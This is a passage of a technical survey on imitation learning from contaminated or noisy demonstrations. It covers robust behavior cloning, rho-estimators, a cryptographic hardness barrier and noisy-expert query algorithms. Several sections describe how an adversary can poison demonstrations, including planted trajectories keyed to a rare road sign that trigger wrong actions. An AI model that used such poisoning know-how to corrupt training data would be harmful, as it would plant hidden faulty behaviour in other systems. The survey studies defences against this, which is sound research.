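The comparison policy, π′, is whichever candidate beats π by the widest margin. In the example, A's worst result is a loss to B by 0.1. B's worst result is 0, against itself, so the learner chooses B. Liu had previously helped apply the approach to reconstructing a signal from a small number of measurements, some of which may be outliers (Jalal, Dimakis and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*).

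### Robust Behavior Cloning, step by step

Liu and colleagues start with N state-action pairs from an expert. An adversary has altered the states or actions in a fraction ε of them. The learner shuffles the pairs into batches of size b, where b is at most 1/(3ε), which gives at least 3εN batches. At most εN of these can contain an altered pair, so at least two thirds are clean.

Finding the exact solution is impractical for neural networks, so Liu and colleagues use the following heuristic:

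1. Create two policy networks, π and π′, with random parameters.
2. Shuffle the data into new batches.
3. Compute ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′) for every batch.
4. Pick the batch with the median difference.
5. Adjust π to reduce the difference on that batch, and π′ to increase it.
6. Repeat from step 2, and return π at the end.

The loss of π′ is subtracted in the difference, so increasing the difference means reducing that loss. Both networks therefore take an ordinary BC step on the same batch. The comparison between them only selects the batch, so in practice RBC is BC with a filter on its data.

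The filter probably catches crude errors because they widen the gap between the two networks' losses. Suppose the networks propose steering values of 0.10 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the expert's recorded action is 0.10. Under squared error, which the experiments used instead of log-loss, the losses are 0 and 0.0004. If someone changes the recorded action to −1, the losses become 1.21 and 1.2544, and the gap between them is about 100 times as large. Batches containing such records then rank at one extreme or the other, far from the median.

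Lecué and Lerasle had proposed the same scheme of descent, ascent and reshuffling. It is unclear whether its output has the same guarantees as the exact solution. Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"*, raised this doubt about the original version, even though the candidates there formed a convex set, which makes optimization easier. Neural network policies do not form a convex set.

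### The two theorems and their proof

The theorems of Liu and colleagues concern the exact objective. They assume a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The first theorem bounds the squared total variation distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. With probability at least 1 − c₁δ, where c₁ is a constant, this distance is at most of order

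log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ.

The first term is the usual error of BC on clean data. The second, τ, is the final value of the objective. Liu and colleagues describe τ as the sum of a part of order 1/b, or equivalently ε, and a part due to imperfect optimization. They do not prove that the first part is of this order.

The second theorem converts the distance into regret. It uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps in the future counts only γ^t as much. With γ = 0.99, the learner in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. The regret is at most of order

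(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

The proof first takes the expert as the comparison policy. Since τ is the largest median difference over all comparison policies, the median difference between the learned policy and the expert is at most τ. At least half the batches therefore have a difference of τ or less. At least two thirds of the batches are clean, so at least a sixth are clean and have a difference of τ or less. On a clean batch, a policy whose log-loss is close to the expert's is probably close to the expert itself, and a concentration inequality makes this precise. Liu and colleagues apply the inequality to the median batch, which may not be clean, but any batch in that sixth would work instead.

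The more serious problem is the N in the first term. A single batch has only b records, which is enough for a term of log(|Π|/δ)/b. To get N instead, the proof multiplies the batch's loss by N/b, as if the batch were as informative as the whole data set. It then treats the average of a power as equal to the power of the average. The power of the average is generally smaller, but the proof needs it to be at least as large. For example, the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, but the square of their average is 4.

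Without the extra factor, the same argument gives a first term of log(|Π|/δ)/b, which does not shrink as N grows. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, for example, log(|Π|/δ) is 18.4. Ignoring constants, the claimed term for 60,000 records and 1 percent contamination is 0.0003, but the argument gives only 0.56. At 10 percent contamination it gives about 6, which is uninformative because a squared total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

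A proof that used all the batches together might do better. For least-squares regression, Lecué and Lerasle prove that the squared error is of the order of the clean-data error or the fraction of outliers, whichever is larger. But their theorem covers at most one outlier in 768 records, and it assumes that two candidates never differ only on rare inputs, as driving policies easily can.

### What the robustness costs

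Even if the first theorem held as written, RBC would not match BC on clean data. With 10 percent contamination, τ is of order 0.1. The first term falls to that level after 184 records, again with a million candidates and constants ignored. After that, the first term hardly matters, so reducing it with more data helps little. The claim of equal data requirements applies only to the first term.

The MOM is also somewhat less precise than the plain mean when no record is bad. According to the survey by Lugosi and Mendelson, its variance in large samples is π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the plain mean, so it needs about 57 percent more data to reach the same precision. That result requires batches that grow with the data, which RBC's limit on batch size does not allow.

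The limit allows batches of at most 33 records at 1 percent contamination, 6 at 5 percent, 3 at 10 percent and 1 at 20 percent. When ε exceeds one third, no batch size meets the condition, although Liu and colleagues state the theorem for any ε below one half.

Small batches can hide errors in rare situations. Suppose the car is at the edge of the lane in 5 percent of the records, and the learner has two candidate policies. The expert's policy steers back into the lane, while the other drives off the road there but is otherwise identical. A learner that allows for 5 percent contamination uses batches of at most six, and about 74 percent of these contain no record from the edge of the lane. The two policies have the same loss on those batches, so the median difference is zero. They therefore tie under the objective, even if every record is clean and there are millions of them. Plain BC on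 the same clean records would choose the expert's policy.

Some of this insensitivity is unavoidable, because an adversary able to corrupt 5 percent of the records could have forged all the recoveries, and no method that allows for such an adversary can establish that they are real. But RBC with batches of six ignores any such difference in situations that make up less than about 11 percent of the records, roughly twice the contamination it allows for. At 20 percent contamination, with one record per batch, it ignores differences in any situation that makes up less than half of the records.

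The example also contradicts the first theorem if τ is taken literally as the final value of the objective. That value is zero here, so under the theorem the error should vanish as the data grows. But if the learner picks the policy that leaves the road, the average squared distance stays at 0.05. Liu and colleagues suggest using the final value to certify that the learned policy is accurate, but a dangerous policy can also have a low final value. The heuristic may also fail to find the strongest comparison policy and so give a value that is too low.

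The regret bound is weaker still. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible total is 100, while the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is therefore informative only if the square root is below 0.01. Ignoring constants, this requires ε to be below 0.0001, or fewer than six bad records in 60,000. Much of this weakness comes from the way the analysis counts individual wrong steps, which also affects clean data. With a million candidate policies, an informative bound would require about 184,000 clean records. Estimators that compare whole trajectories can avoid this dependence on the horizon.

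### Results in simulation

The experiments involved far more contamination than the regret bound allows. Liu and colleagues used four robots from the physics simulator PyBullet: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The experts were programs already trained on these tasks. The main tests used 60,000 state-action pairs and altered the actions in up to 20 percent of them. One version set each altered action to −1 or +1 at random, the limits of its allowed range, and the other set it to a random value anywhere in that range.

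RBC came close to the expert's reward in all four tasks, while plain BC deteriorated sharply. RBC also did better than Noisy BC, which gives less weight to records that are unlikely under the current policy. In another test, Liu and colleagues fixed the contamination at 15 percent and varied the number of records from 5,000 to 80,000. RBC performed almost as well as BC trained on the same number of clean records. Plain BC trained on the corrupted records did not reach the expert's level even with the largest data set.

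RBC must compute the loss on every batch before choosing one. To speed this up, Liu and colleagues trained on several batches near the median instead of one. RBC still took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long as BC to reach 95 percent of the expert's reward, though they call the running times comparable. On Hopper, RBC took 368 seconds, compared with 88 for BC on clean data. Liu and colleagues do not report the batch size, so it is unclear whether the tests at 20 percent contamination met the theorem's condition, which would have required batches of one.

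These results show that RBC can tolerate a large amount of random error, but the theory is about an adversary. The altered actions did not depend on the state, and positive and negative errors largely canceled out. A policy trained on squared error learns the average recorded action. If the expert's action is 0.5 and 20 percent of the records change to −1 or +1 at random, that average is 0.4. An attacker who set all of those records to −1 would lower the average to 0.2, a shift three times as large. An attacker could also concentrate the changes in a few critical situations, such as when Hopper lands, and make them consistent enough that both networks learn them.

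The altered actions were also easy for simpler methods to handle. For example, training on absolute error fits the median recorded action, and random changes to 20 percent of the records would barely move that median. Liu and colleagues did not compare RBC with this method. They also did not alter any states, test an attack designed against RBC, or use data from people. Because they altered the actions only after recording, the errors did not affect later states.

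Later experiments show how much these choices can matter. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, altered 30 percent of the data in nine simulated tasks, either at random or by searching for changes that would lower the predicted future reward. The table gives the average score of plain BC. BC does not use rewards, so the first row is in effect its score on clean data.

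| Altered part of the data | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| States | 27.2 | 31.2 |
| Actions | 26.6 | 6.3 |

Random changes to states did about as much damage as random changes to actions. Adversarial changes to actions did far more damage than random ones, even though they affected the same share of the data. Success against random changes is therefore weak evidence that a method would withstand an attacker.

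Xu and colleagues also tested a method labeled RBC, which is a variant of Noisy BC rather than the MOM method. It scored only slightly higher than plain BC, averaging 33.7 against 31.1 under random changes and 27.7 against 25.5 under adversarial ones.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) compares plain BC with six methods that learn from recorded rewards. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which studies poisoned demonstrations specifically, compares its own method with plain BC and two reward-based methods. Neither comparison includes the MOM method, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from the four simulated robots in the original experiments.

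## The best guarantee possible for cloning from contaminated trajectories

Contamination causes some regret that no learner can avoid, even with unlimited data and computing power. One estimator comes within a constant factor of this minimum when the expert is deterministic. It evaluates whole trajectories, and its guarantee does not worsen as tasks get longer, unlike the guarantee for median-of-means cloning. However, nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for neural networks. Below, ε is the fraction of whole trajectories that may be contaminated.

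### The regret no learner can avoid

At the fork described earlier, Huber contamination of 10 percent meant that the expert's true share of left turns could be anything from 0.644 to 0.756. Suppose the learner picks the middle and goes left 70 percent of the time. The expert would collect 0.056R more than the learner if its share is 0.756 and only left turns earn the reward R, or if its share is 0.644 and only right turns earn it. The learner has no reward data to distinguish these cases, and moving toward one end of the range increases its possible regret at the other.

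The same argument works for whole trajectories. Take two experts whose trajectory distributions are ε/(1 − ε) apart in total variation. An adversary can add to each expert's data the trajectories that the other expert produces more often. Genuine trajectories make up a share 1 − ε of the data, so the adversary needs to add a share (1 − ε) · ε/(1 − ε) = ε, which is the share it controls. The two contaminated datasets then follow the same distribution, so the learner cannot tell which expert it is copying.

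Whatever policy the learner returns, its total variation distances from the two experts add up to at least ε/(1 − ε), so at least one of them is half of that or more. When each state includes the history so far, some reward function converts the whole distance into regret. For at least one of the experts, the regret can therefore be as high as

Rε / (2(1 − ε)),

or more. This is 0.005R at 1 percent contamination and 0.056R at 10 percent, regardless of the horizon or the number of demonstrations.

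This floor remains even if the expert is deterministic. Suppose one drive in nine starts at an unusual junction where the expert always turns the same way. If 10 percent of the data is bad, the adversary can plant drives that start at the junction and turn the other way. Genuine and planted drives from the junction then each make up 10 percent of the data, and the learner can only guess which way the expert turns. An adversary who can choose which drives to replace raises the floor at the fork from 0.056R to 0.1R, because it widens the range of possible experts to between 0.58 and 0.78.

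### Why clean data needs no horizon factor

In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved a horizon-free bound for clean data. Their bound is the starting point for the contaminated case because their analysis treats each trajectory as a single observation.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so they cancel when the learner compares two policies π and π′ on the same trajectory o:

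P_π(o) / P_π′(o) = ∏ π(a_h | s_h) / π′(a_h | s_h),

where the product runs over the H steps. The learner can therefore compare how well two policies explain an entire drive without knowing how the car responds to the steering wheel.

Because BC is maximum likelihood, a wrong policy can win only if it makes the n recorded drives at least as likely as the expert's policy does. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions, in the form without the ½. On drives by the expert, the square root of the likelihood ratio in favor of the wrong policy averages 1 − D²/2. Over n independent drives, the product of these square roots averages (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The chance that the wrong policy wins cannot exceed this average. Adding up the chances for all the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy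 satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 3,700 drives are enough to rule out every policy with D² above 0.01, whether a drive has 6 steps or 600. The regret is then at most 4R · D² if the expert is deterministic, and at most R · D if the expert's behavior varies.

This proof averages over the expert's drives, so it does not cover planted ones. On a planted drive, the likelihood ratio can favor a wrong policy by an arbitrarily large factor.

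### Limiting the influence of one trajectory

A model is misspecified when none of its candidates generates the data, as generally happens once the data mixes expert and planted drives. Rohatgi and colleagues study how well a learner can do under misspecification. They measure a method by its approximation ratio, which compares the learned policy with the best candidate in Π when data is unlimited. A ratio of 5 means that the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the data is at most five times the best candidate's.

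The method with the best ratio in their analysis is the ρ-estimator, a robust replacement for maximum likelihood that statisticians developed for general use. Applied to trajectories, it looks for the policy that solves

min over π of max over π′ of Σ τ( ∏ π(a_h | s_h) / π′(a_h | s_h) ),

where the sum runs over the n trajectories and

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1).

As in RBC, the method compares π with a rival policy π′, chosen to explain the data better than π if possible. If τ(x) were −log x, the rival would not affect the choice of π, and the method would be plain BC. When the two policies explain a trajectory about equally well, τ is close to a quarter of −log x, so the method treats ordinary trajectories much as BC does. But unlike −log x, τ is always between −1 and 1.

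| Likelihood ratio x on one trajectory | −log x | τ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 at each of 600 steps | 1,382 | 1.000 |

In the earlier example with 99 good records and one bad one, BC chose the sloppy policy, but the ρ-estimator chooses the precise one. When it compares the precise policy with the sloppy one, each good record adds −0.026 to the precise policy's total, or −2.6 for all 99, and the bad record adds only 0.99. The total is −1.6, and a negative total favors the precise policy.

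Theorem 3.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's trajectories and the data distribution is at most of order

log(|Π|/δ)/n + the smallest such distance for any policy in Π.

The first term matches the clean-data result. The approximation ratio is a constant (68 in the proof) that does not depend on H.

### Applying the theorem to contaminated data

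Theorem 3.1 concerns misspecification in general, but a bound for contamination follows from it in a few steps. Under Huber's model, the data follows the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of the clean expert's trajectories. The mixture gives every trajectory at least 1 − ε times its probability under P. Putting this into the definition of squared Hellinger distance shows that the mixture and P are at most

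2 − 2√(1 − ε)

apart, which is 0.0100 at 1 percent contamination and 0.103 at 10 percent, or about ε in both cases. If Π contains the expert's policy, the best candidate is therefore within about ε of the data. By the theorem, the learned policy is within the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε of the data. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the learned policy's squared distance from the clean expert is of the same order:

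log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε.

The horizon does not appear in the bound. Ignoring constants, with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, the first term falls to 0.01 after about 1,800 trajectories. At 1 percent contamination, collecting more trajectories beyond that brings little benefit.

Theorem 3.1 assumes that all trajectories come from some policy acting in the real environment, but a planted recording can show a car jumping from one street to another, which no policy could produce. *Rho-estimators revisited* (Baraud and Birgé, 2016) proves a more general theorem that allows the data to follow any distribution, including one that produces trajectories impossible under every candidate. The bound does not depend on which formula the learner uses for the candidates' probabilities on impossible trajectories, but its constant is larger, about 150 instead of 68.

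Maximum likelihood lacks this protection. In an example from Baraud and Birgé, the task is to find the center of a bell curve. They change each candidate curve's formula at a single point, which does not affect the probability of any interval. With enough data, the maximum likelihood estimate of the center then almost always equals the largest observation.

Their theorem still requires the trajectories to be independent, though they need not follow the same distribution. It therefore covers Huber's model, as well as an adversary who decides in advance which trajectories to replace and with what. It does not cover the strong contamination model, in which the adversary inspects the clean trajectories first, because this makes the altered collection dependent.

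The limits on τ resolve this problem as well, at least for a finite Π. Altering one trajectory changes the total for any pair of policies by at most 2, so altering εn of them changes the average by at most 2ε, however the adversary chooses them. With high probability, the averages over the original clean trajectories are accurate for all pairs of policies simultaneously, so the averages over the altered trajectories are accurate to within an extra 2ε. Carrying this error through the proof of Theorem 3.1 adds a term of order ε to the squared distance, so the bound keeps its form. Like the bound for Huber's model, this one is derived from the published proof and is not part of the theorem.

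For a deterministic expert, the regret is then of order R · (log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε), which matches the unavoidable regret up to a constant. For a stochastic expert, converting the distance into regret introduces a square root, so even with unlimited data the bound is of order R√ε, while the unavoidable regret is of order Rε. An older method, the Scheffé tournament, avoids the square root by working with total variation directly. But it requires the probability that each candidate policy produces certain sets of trajectories, and as Rohatgi and colleagues note, the learner cannot use it without knowing the environment's dynamics.

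The constants are large. With unlimited data and 1 percent contamination by the stronger adversary, the derivation above guarantees only that regret is below about 0.73R, whereas the floor is about 0.01R. At 0.1 percent contamination, the guarantee is about 0.25R. Such constants often come from loose inequalities in a proof, so the estimator may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use unless contamination is very rare. It also doesn't help when the expert errs at random steps throughout, because nearly every long trajectory is then bad.

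### What log-loss cloning pays for a long horizon

For plain BC, the damage from misspecification grows with the horizon H. Rohatgi and colleagues use a number W to bound the factor by which any candidate policy can underestimate an action's probability. If every policy in Π gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, W is 100. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the approximation ratio of log-loss BC is at most of order H log W/δ. A variant removes the division by δ but needs more data as H grows.

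Ignoring constants, at H = 100, W = 100 and ε = 0.01, even the variant's contamination term is 100 × 4.6 × 0.01 = 4.6, while the ρ-estimator's is 0.01. A squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2, so the variant's bound is vacuous no matter how much data the learner has.

Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the data comes from some policy acting in the environment. This is a mild assumption for text, where the state is everything written so far and any mixture of genuine and planted continuations corresponds to some policy. It may fail for driving recordings, since planted ones can violate the laws of physics.

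The factor of H log W reflects a real weakness of log-loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with their example of two imperfect policies, mentioned earlier, which can also describe an attack. Suppose an attacker plants one drive in every thousand. Each planted drive shows a road sign that never occurs in the genuine data, followed by 100 wrong actions. The learner has two candidates:

- The expert's policy is perfect on ordinary drives. After the strange sign, it gives the wrong action a probability of 0.01 at each step.
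- The flawed policy always takes the wrong actions after the strange sign. It also makes an error at the first step of 20 percent of the drives that begin on a certain type of road, and 46 percent of genuine drives do.

Over a thousand drives, the expert's policy has a log-loss of 100 × 4.6 = 460, all of it from the single planted drive. The flawed policy has a log-loss of 0.22 on each of about 460 genuine drives, or about 103 in total. BC therefore chooses the flawed policy, which makes an error on about 9 percent of drives even though only 0.1 percent of the data is bad. The ρ-estimator would choose the expert's policy, because the planted drive counts against it by at most 1, while the 460 genuine drives count in its favor by about 26.

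If policies can give an action a probability of zero, W has no limit, and neither does the approximation ratio of log-loss BC.

### A barrier for methods that judge one step at a time

Changing the loss function does not remove the dependence on H if the learner still adds up a separate loss for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for any learner that fixes its policy for step 1, then for step 2, and so on, using only the expert's behavior up to the current step. The result holds even when the learner knows that behavior exactly, so more data would not help.

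In the proof, the learner must in effect guess a secret sequence of H left and right turns, which the expert follows from every starting point. There are 2^H starting points, each labeled with a different sequence of turns. For each step, the learner must pick a rule from a given set. Each rule is based on one complete sequence and makes that sequence's turn at the current step, but it fails if the drive began at the starting point labeled with that sequence.

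The best policy uses the rule for the secret sequence at every step, so it fails at only one starting point. A learner that works step by step cannot do this, because when it picks a rule for step 10, it has seen only the first ten turns and must guess the rest. The guess usually proves wrong within a few steps. The learner must then either switch to a rule built around another sequence, which adds another starting point at which the policy fails, or keep the wrong sequence and miss a turn on every drive. On average, the learner's error is at least H/8 times the smallest possible error.

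This result has two limitations. The smallest possible error in the construction is 2^(−H), which for 100 steps is less than one in 10^30, so the proof does not show that every step-by-step loss incurs a factor of H at realistic levels of contamination. The proof also requires policies to have separate parameters for each step, whereas neural networks usually share parameters across steps. The example with the strange road sign has neither limitation, but it applies only to log-loss.

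### Two partial repairs

Rohatgi and colleagues offer two modifications that make log-loss BC more reliable, though neither removes the factor of H. The first uses cross-validation to eliminate the division by δ. The learner splits the data into about 2 log(2/δ) parts, or roughly ten for δ = 0.01. It trains a policy with BC on each of the first five parts, then uses the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among them. With so few candidates, the ρ-estimator is easy to compute.

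This gives some protection against a handful of planted trajectories. If there are four, at least one of the five policies has trained on clean data, and the ρ-estimator will choose a policy that is nearly as good as that one or better. The learner would need many more parts to protect against a fixed fraction of bad data. At 1 percent contamination, it would have to train each policy on fewer than 50 trajectories to be sure that one part is clean, and that is too few to choose well among a million candidates.

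The other modification, smoothing, replaces each candidate's probability for a recorded action with a weighted average of that probability and the expert's own:

(1 − λ) · π(a | s) + λ · π*(a | s), with λ = 1/(H²n).

The average is at least λ times the expert's probability, so no single step can have an unlimited effect. In the bound, log(Hn) then replaces the limit W. The learner must know the probability of each recorded action under the expert's policy. This is realistic when a small language model learns from a larger one, but human drivers cannot supply these probabilities.

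Smoothing also does not carry over directly to contaminated data. In the theorem, π* is the policy that generated all the data. With planted trajectories, π* would be a mixture of the expert and the attacker, and nobody can look up the mixture's probabilities.

### Whether a fast algorithm could do better

The ρ-estimator can be computed by comparing every pair of policies, but a million candidates form about a trillion pairs, and a neural network has far more possible parameter settings than that. Searching with gradients is also difficult, because two policies must be optimized against each other and the objective contains a product of H probability ratios.

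To find out whether a faster method could match it, Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified language model. The model describes each possible next word by a fixed list of d numbers, called features, and learns one weight for each feature. Words with a higher weighted sum are more probable. Log-loss BC runs efficiently on this model and, with the cross-validation step, has an approximation ratio proportional to H.

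Their Theorem 5.3 shows that, if a certain cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than every fixed power of H when d is at least H. This rules out a constant ratio like the ρ-estimator's, but a ratio of √H might be possible. The theorem also applies to learners that may return a policy outside Π, but not to learners that know the expert's probabilities.

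The cryptographic problem is Learning Parities with Noise (LPN). The task is to recover a secret list of some of the switches in a row of n. Each example gives a random setting of all the switches and a label, even or odd, for the number of listed switches that are on. A fixed share of the labels, such as a quarter, are wrong. Ordinary algebra would reveal the list if every label were correct, but with the errors, the best known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). The theorem assumes that even distinguishing these labels from coin flips takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), so the exponent grows almost as fast as n.

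The proof turns an LPN problem into an imitation problem. The switches are the prompt, and the text that follows is H symbols, each giving a very weak hint about the label. Because each hint is so weak, one of the simplified models can imitate the text fairly well. But together the H hints are enough to reveal the label, so a fast learner with a low approximation ratio would produce a policy that predicts the labels, which would solve LPN.

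A learner can achieve a ratio below H by using more computing time. When there are only two actions, Rohatgi and colleagues divide each trajectory into blocks of K steps and apply a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block. This reduces the ratio to the order of H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but grows very quickly as K increases.

### Does the cryptographic assumption still hold?

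Several discoveries in late 2026 bear on the LPN assumption. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, dates the refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by Anthropic and OpenAI to late October and reports a simpler one a month later. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. LPN concerns typical random cases of a different problem, so refuting ETH does not automatically refute the LPN assumption.

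The new methods may still apply to similar problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It applies the method behind the refutation to certain forms of learning with errors, a relative of LPN that uses arithmetic with larger numbers. The resulting running time is 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N is the size of the encoded problem. The derivation depends on a theorem from the earlier work, and the paper does not claim a practical attack.

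A speedup of this form would not contradict the assumption about LPN. Dividing the exponent by √log n still leaves it growing almost as fast as n, and the best known LPN algorithm already divides it by log n. To refute the assumption, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent to something like n^0.99.

In *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, Brumfiel (2026) reported on November 30 on an attack on lattice-based encryption, which commonly relies on learning with errors. Experts said the attack posed no immediate risk to the public and might never be usable. An attack on learning with errors does not necessarily work on learning parity with noise (LPN).

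None of these results refutes the LPN assumption, and it appears to remain unrefuted as of early December 2026, but such rapid progress on related problems is a reason to be less confident in it. If it proved false, an efficient learner with a much lower approximation ratio might exist, but someone would still have to find it. The minimum regret, the ρ-estimator's guarantee and the barrier for step-by-step methods would not change, because their proofs do not assume that any problem is computationally hard.

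## Experts who err at every step, and the value of asking them again

Guarantees for contaminated trajectories help little when the expert makes random errors throughout, because almost every long trajectory then contains an error. Sriraman and colleagues study such a noisy expert but judge the learner against the clean one. On long tasks, fixed recordings can be nearly useless for matching the clean expert, even if the learner knows the error rate η and the noise policy ν exactly. Querying the same noisy expert can be far more informative.

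### Why recordings run out

Plain BC would copy the errors too. If the noise distribution is known, the learner can correct for it by adding the noise to each candidate policy and choosing the candidate whose noisy version makes the recordings most likely. The clean-data analysis then applies to the noisy versions, so the chosen policy's noisy version is close to the noisy expert, whatever the horizon. However, two policies can have almost identical noisy versions and still behave very differently without the noise.

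The proof uses a construction like a road with 100 junctions. Going straight leads to the next junction, and any turn leads into a field that the car cannot leave. Two candidate experts both go straight at the first 99 junctions, but at the last, one goes straight and the other turns left. At each earlier junction, the noise sends the car into the field with probability η. Only drives that reach the last junction can show which candidate is the expert.

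| Error rate η | Drives that reach the last junction | (1 − η)^−(H+2) for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 187 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3.9 billion | 7.7 billion |

The last column is the factor by which noise multiplies the number of recordings in the guarantee. For a deterministic expert, Sriraman and colleagues show that about

(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ)/ε

trajectories are enough to bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert down to ε (here ε is a target for accuracy, not a share of bad data). The road shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Their formal lower bound for all offline methods covers only very small ε, at most about 0.00006 for 100 steps. But on the road, a learner that picks the wrong candidate gets every drive wrong, so the recordings are just as inadequate for a modest target.

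Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, had already constructed a task in which any learner limited to noisy recordings needs on the order of 2^H of them. The newer result shows how the number of recordings needed depends on the error rate η. The increase is mild while η is below about 1/H, but for a 600-step drive with errors at 2 percent of steps, the number is multiplied by about 190,000.

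Real tasks may be easier to learn from demonstrations than the road example, where the driver cannot recover from a single error and the only thing left to learn is at the last junction. If the driver could return from the field, far more recordings would show that junction. The problem also arises only if the expert actually makes the errors, since a fault in the recording alone would not stop the drive from reaching the end.

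### Asking in the states the learner reaches

If the learner drives and asks the noisy expert at each state what it would do, a wrong answer cannot put the car in the field, because nobody acts on it. The learner goes straight at the first 99 junctions, where the two candidates agree, and reaches the last one every time. In the construction, the noise at the last junction chooses between straight and left at random, so with η = 0.2 the expert answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The majority answer from five drives therefore identifies the correct candidate more than 99 percent of the time, whereas billions of recordings might not be enough to identify it.

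Sriraman and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the states that the learned policy visits, they compare the expert's answers with those a noisy version of the learned policy would give. If the expert and the learned policy are both deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance between their clean trajectories is at most a constant times (1 + η)/(1 − η)² times the distance between the answers. At η = 0.2, the factor (1 + η)/(1 − η)² is 1.9, whether the drive has 10 steps or 10,000.

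DAgger makes the same kind of queries, but Foster and colleagues proved that with a clean expert these queries do not improve on BC in the worst case. With a noisy expert they can, which may help explain the success of on-policy distillation (OPD). In OPD, a student language model writes a text, and a teacher model gives feedback on each token (a fragment of text) based on what the student has written so far.

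### NAIL, step by step

NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) turns the idea into an algorithm for known noise:

1. Give every candidate policy in Π the same weight.
2. Drive once with the weighted mixture of candidates, so that each action's probability is the weighted average of the probabilities the candidates give it.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action at every state on that drive.
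4. For each candidate, multiply together the probabilities that its noisy version gives to the H answers. Take the H-th root, multiply the candidate's weight by the result, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for n rounds, then return the mixture from a round chosen at random.

The H-th root makes the algorithm change its weights more slowly. Suppose two candidates differ at only one of 100 steps, and the expert's answer there has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The first candidate's weight would grow ninefold relative to the second's without the root, but it grows by only 2.2 percent with it. The proof needs these smaller changes because a mixture that averages the candidates separately at each step may fit a whole sequence of answers worse than the candidates do on average.

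On average, NAIL's squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of order

(H/(1 − η)) · √(log|Π|/n).

Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of H² log|Π|/((1 − η)²ε²) rounds, which grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. Some growth with the horizon is unavoidable if the expert's behavior varies. For example, one expert might very occasionally brake early and another very occasionally brake late, while the noise often causes both. The noise then hides the difference between the experts at every step, and any learner needs at least on the order of ηH/((1 − η)²ε²) rounds to tell them apart.

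This leaves a gap of a factor of H between NAIL and the lower bound. Sriraman and colleagues close it with another algorithm, which runs each candidate policy in turn and eliminates it if some other candidate fits the expert's answers much better. But the number of rounds is proportional to the number of candidates, which makes the algorithm impractical for a million policies.

### When the learner does not know the noise

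Asking an expert more questions does not help if two explanations predict the same answers. One expert might always intend to go straight, with noise changing the answer to "left" 20 percent of the time. Another might intend to turn left on a ninth of visits, with noise changing the answer to "left" 10 percent of the time. Both answer "left" exactly 20 percent of the time, so no number of questions can distinguish them.

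The assumptions that Sriraman and colleagues make about unknown noise also resolve this ambiguity. Assuming a deterministic expert rules out the second explanation. Assuming smooth noise, which picks any particular action with probability at most ρ, means that wrong answers are spread over many actions. Because η is unknown, the learner also needs an upper limit α on η, with α(1 + ρ) < 1, so that the right answer is the most likely one in every state.

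Their algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, needs α and ρ but not η or ν. In each state, it takes the action whose supporting candidates have the most total weight. Whenever a candidate agrees with one of the expert's answers, NAILGUN multiplies that candidate's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)), which is 20 for α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01.

If the car departs from the clean expert at any point on a drive, candidates holding at least half the weight must disagree with the expert somewhere on that drive. The expert's answers then reduce those candidates' weight relative to the expert's policy. With a million candidates and the same α and ρ, the expected number of drives with any mistake is at most about 38, regardless of the length of the drives or the number of rounds. The average squared Hellinger distance is of order log|Π|/((1 − α(1 + ρ))²n), which does not depend on H.

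The guarantees imply very different amounts of data. The table assumes 100 steps, a million candidates, a target distance of 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and α = η, and it ignores constants.

| Method | Needed at η = 0.05 | Needed at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings, known noise, deterministic expert | 26,000 recordings | 1 trillion recordings |
| NAIL, known noise, any expert | 15 million rounds | 22 million rounds |
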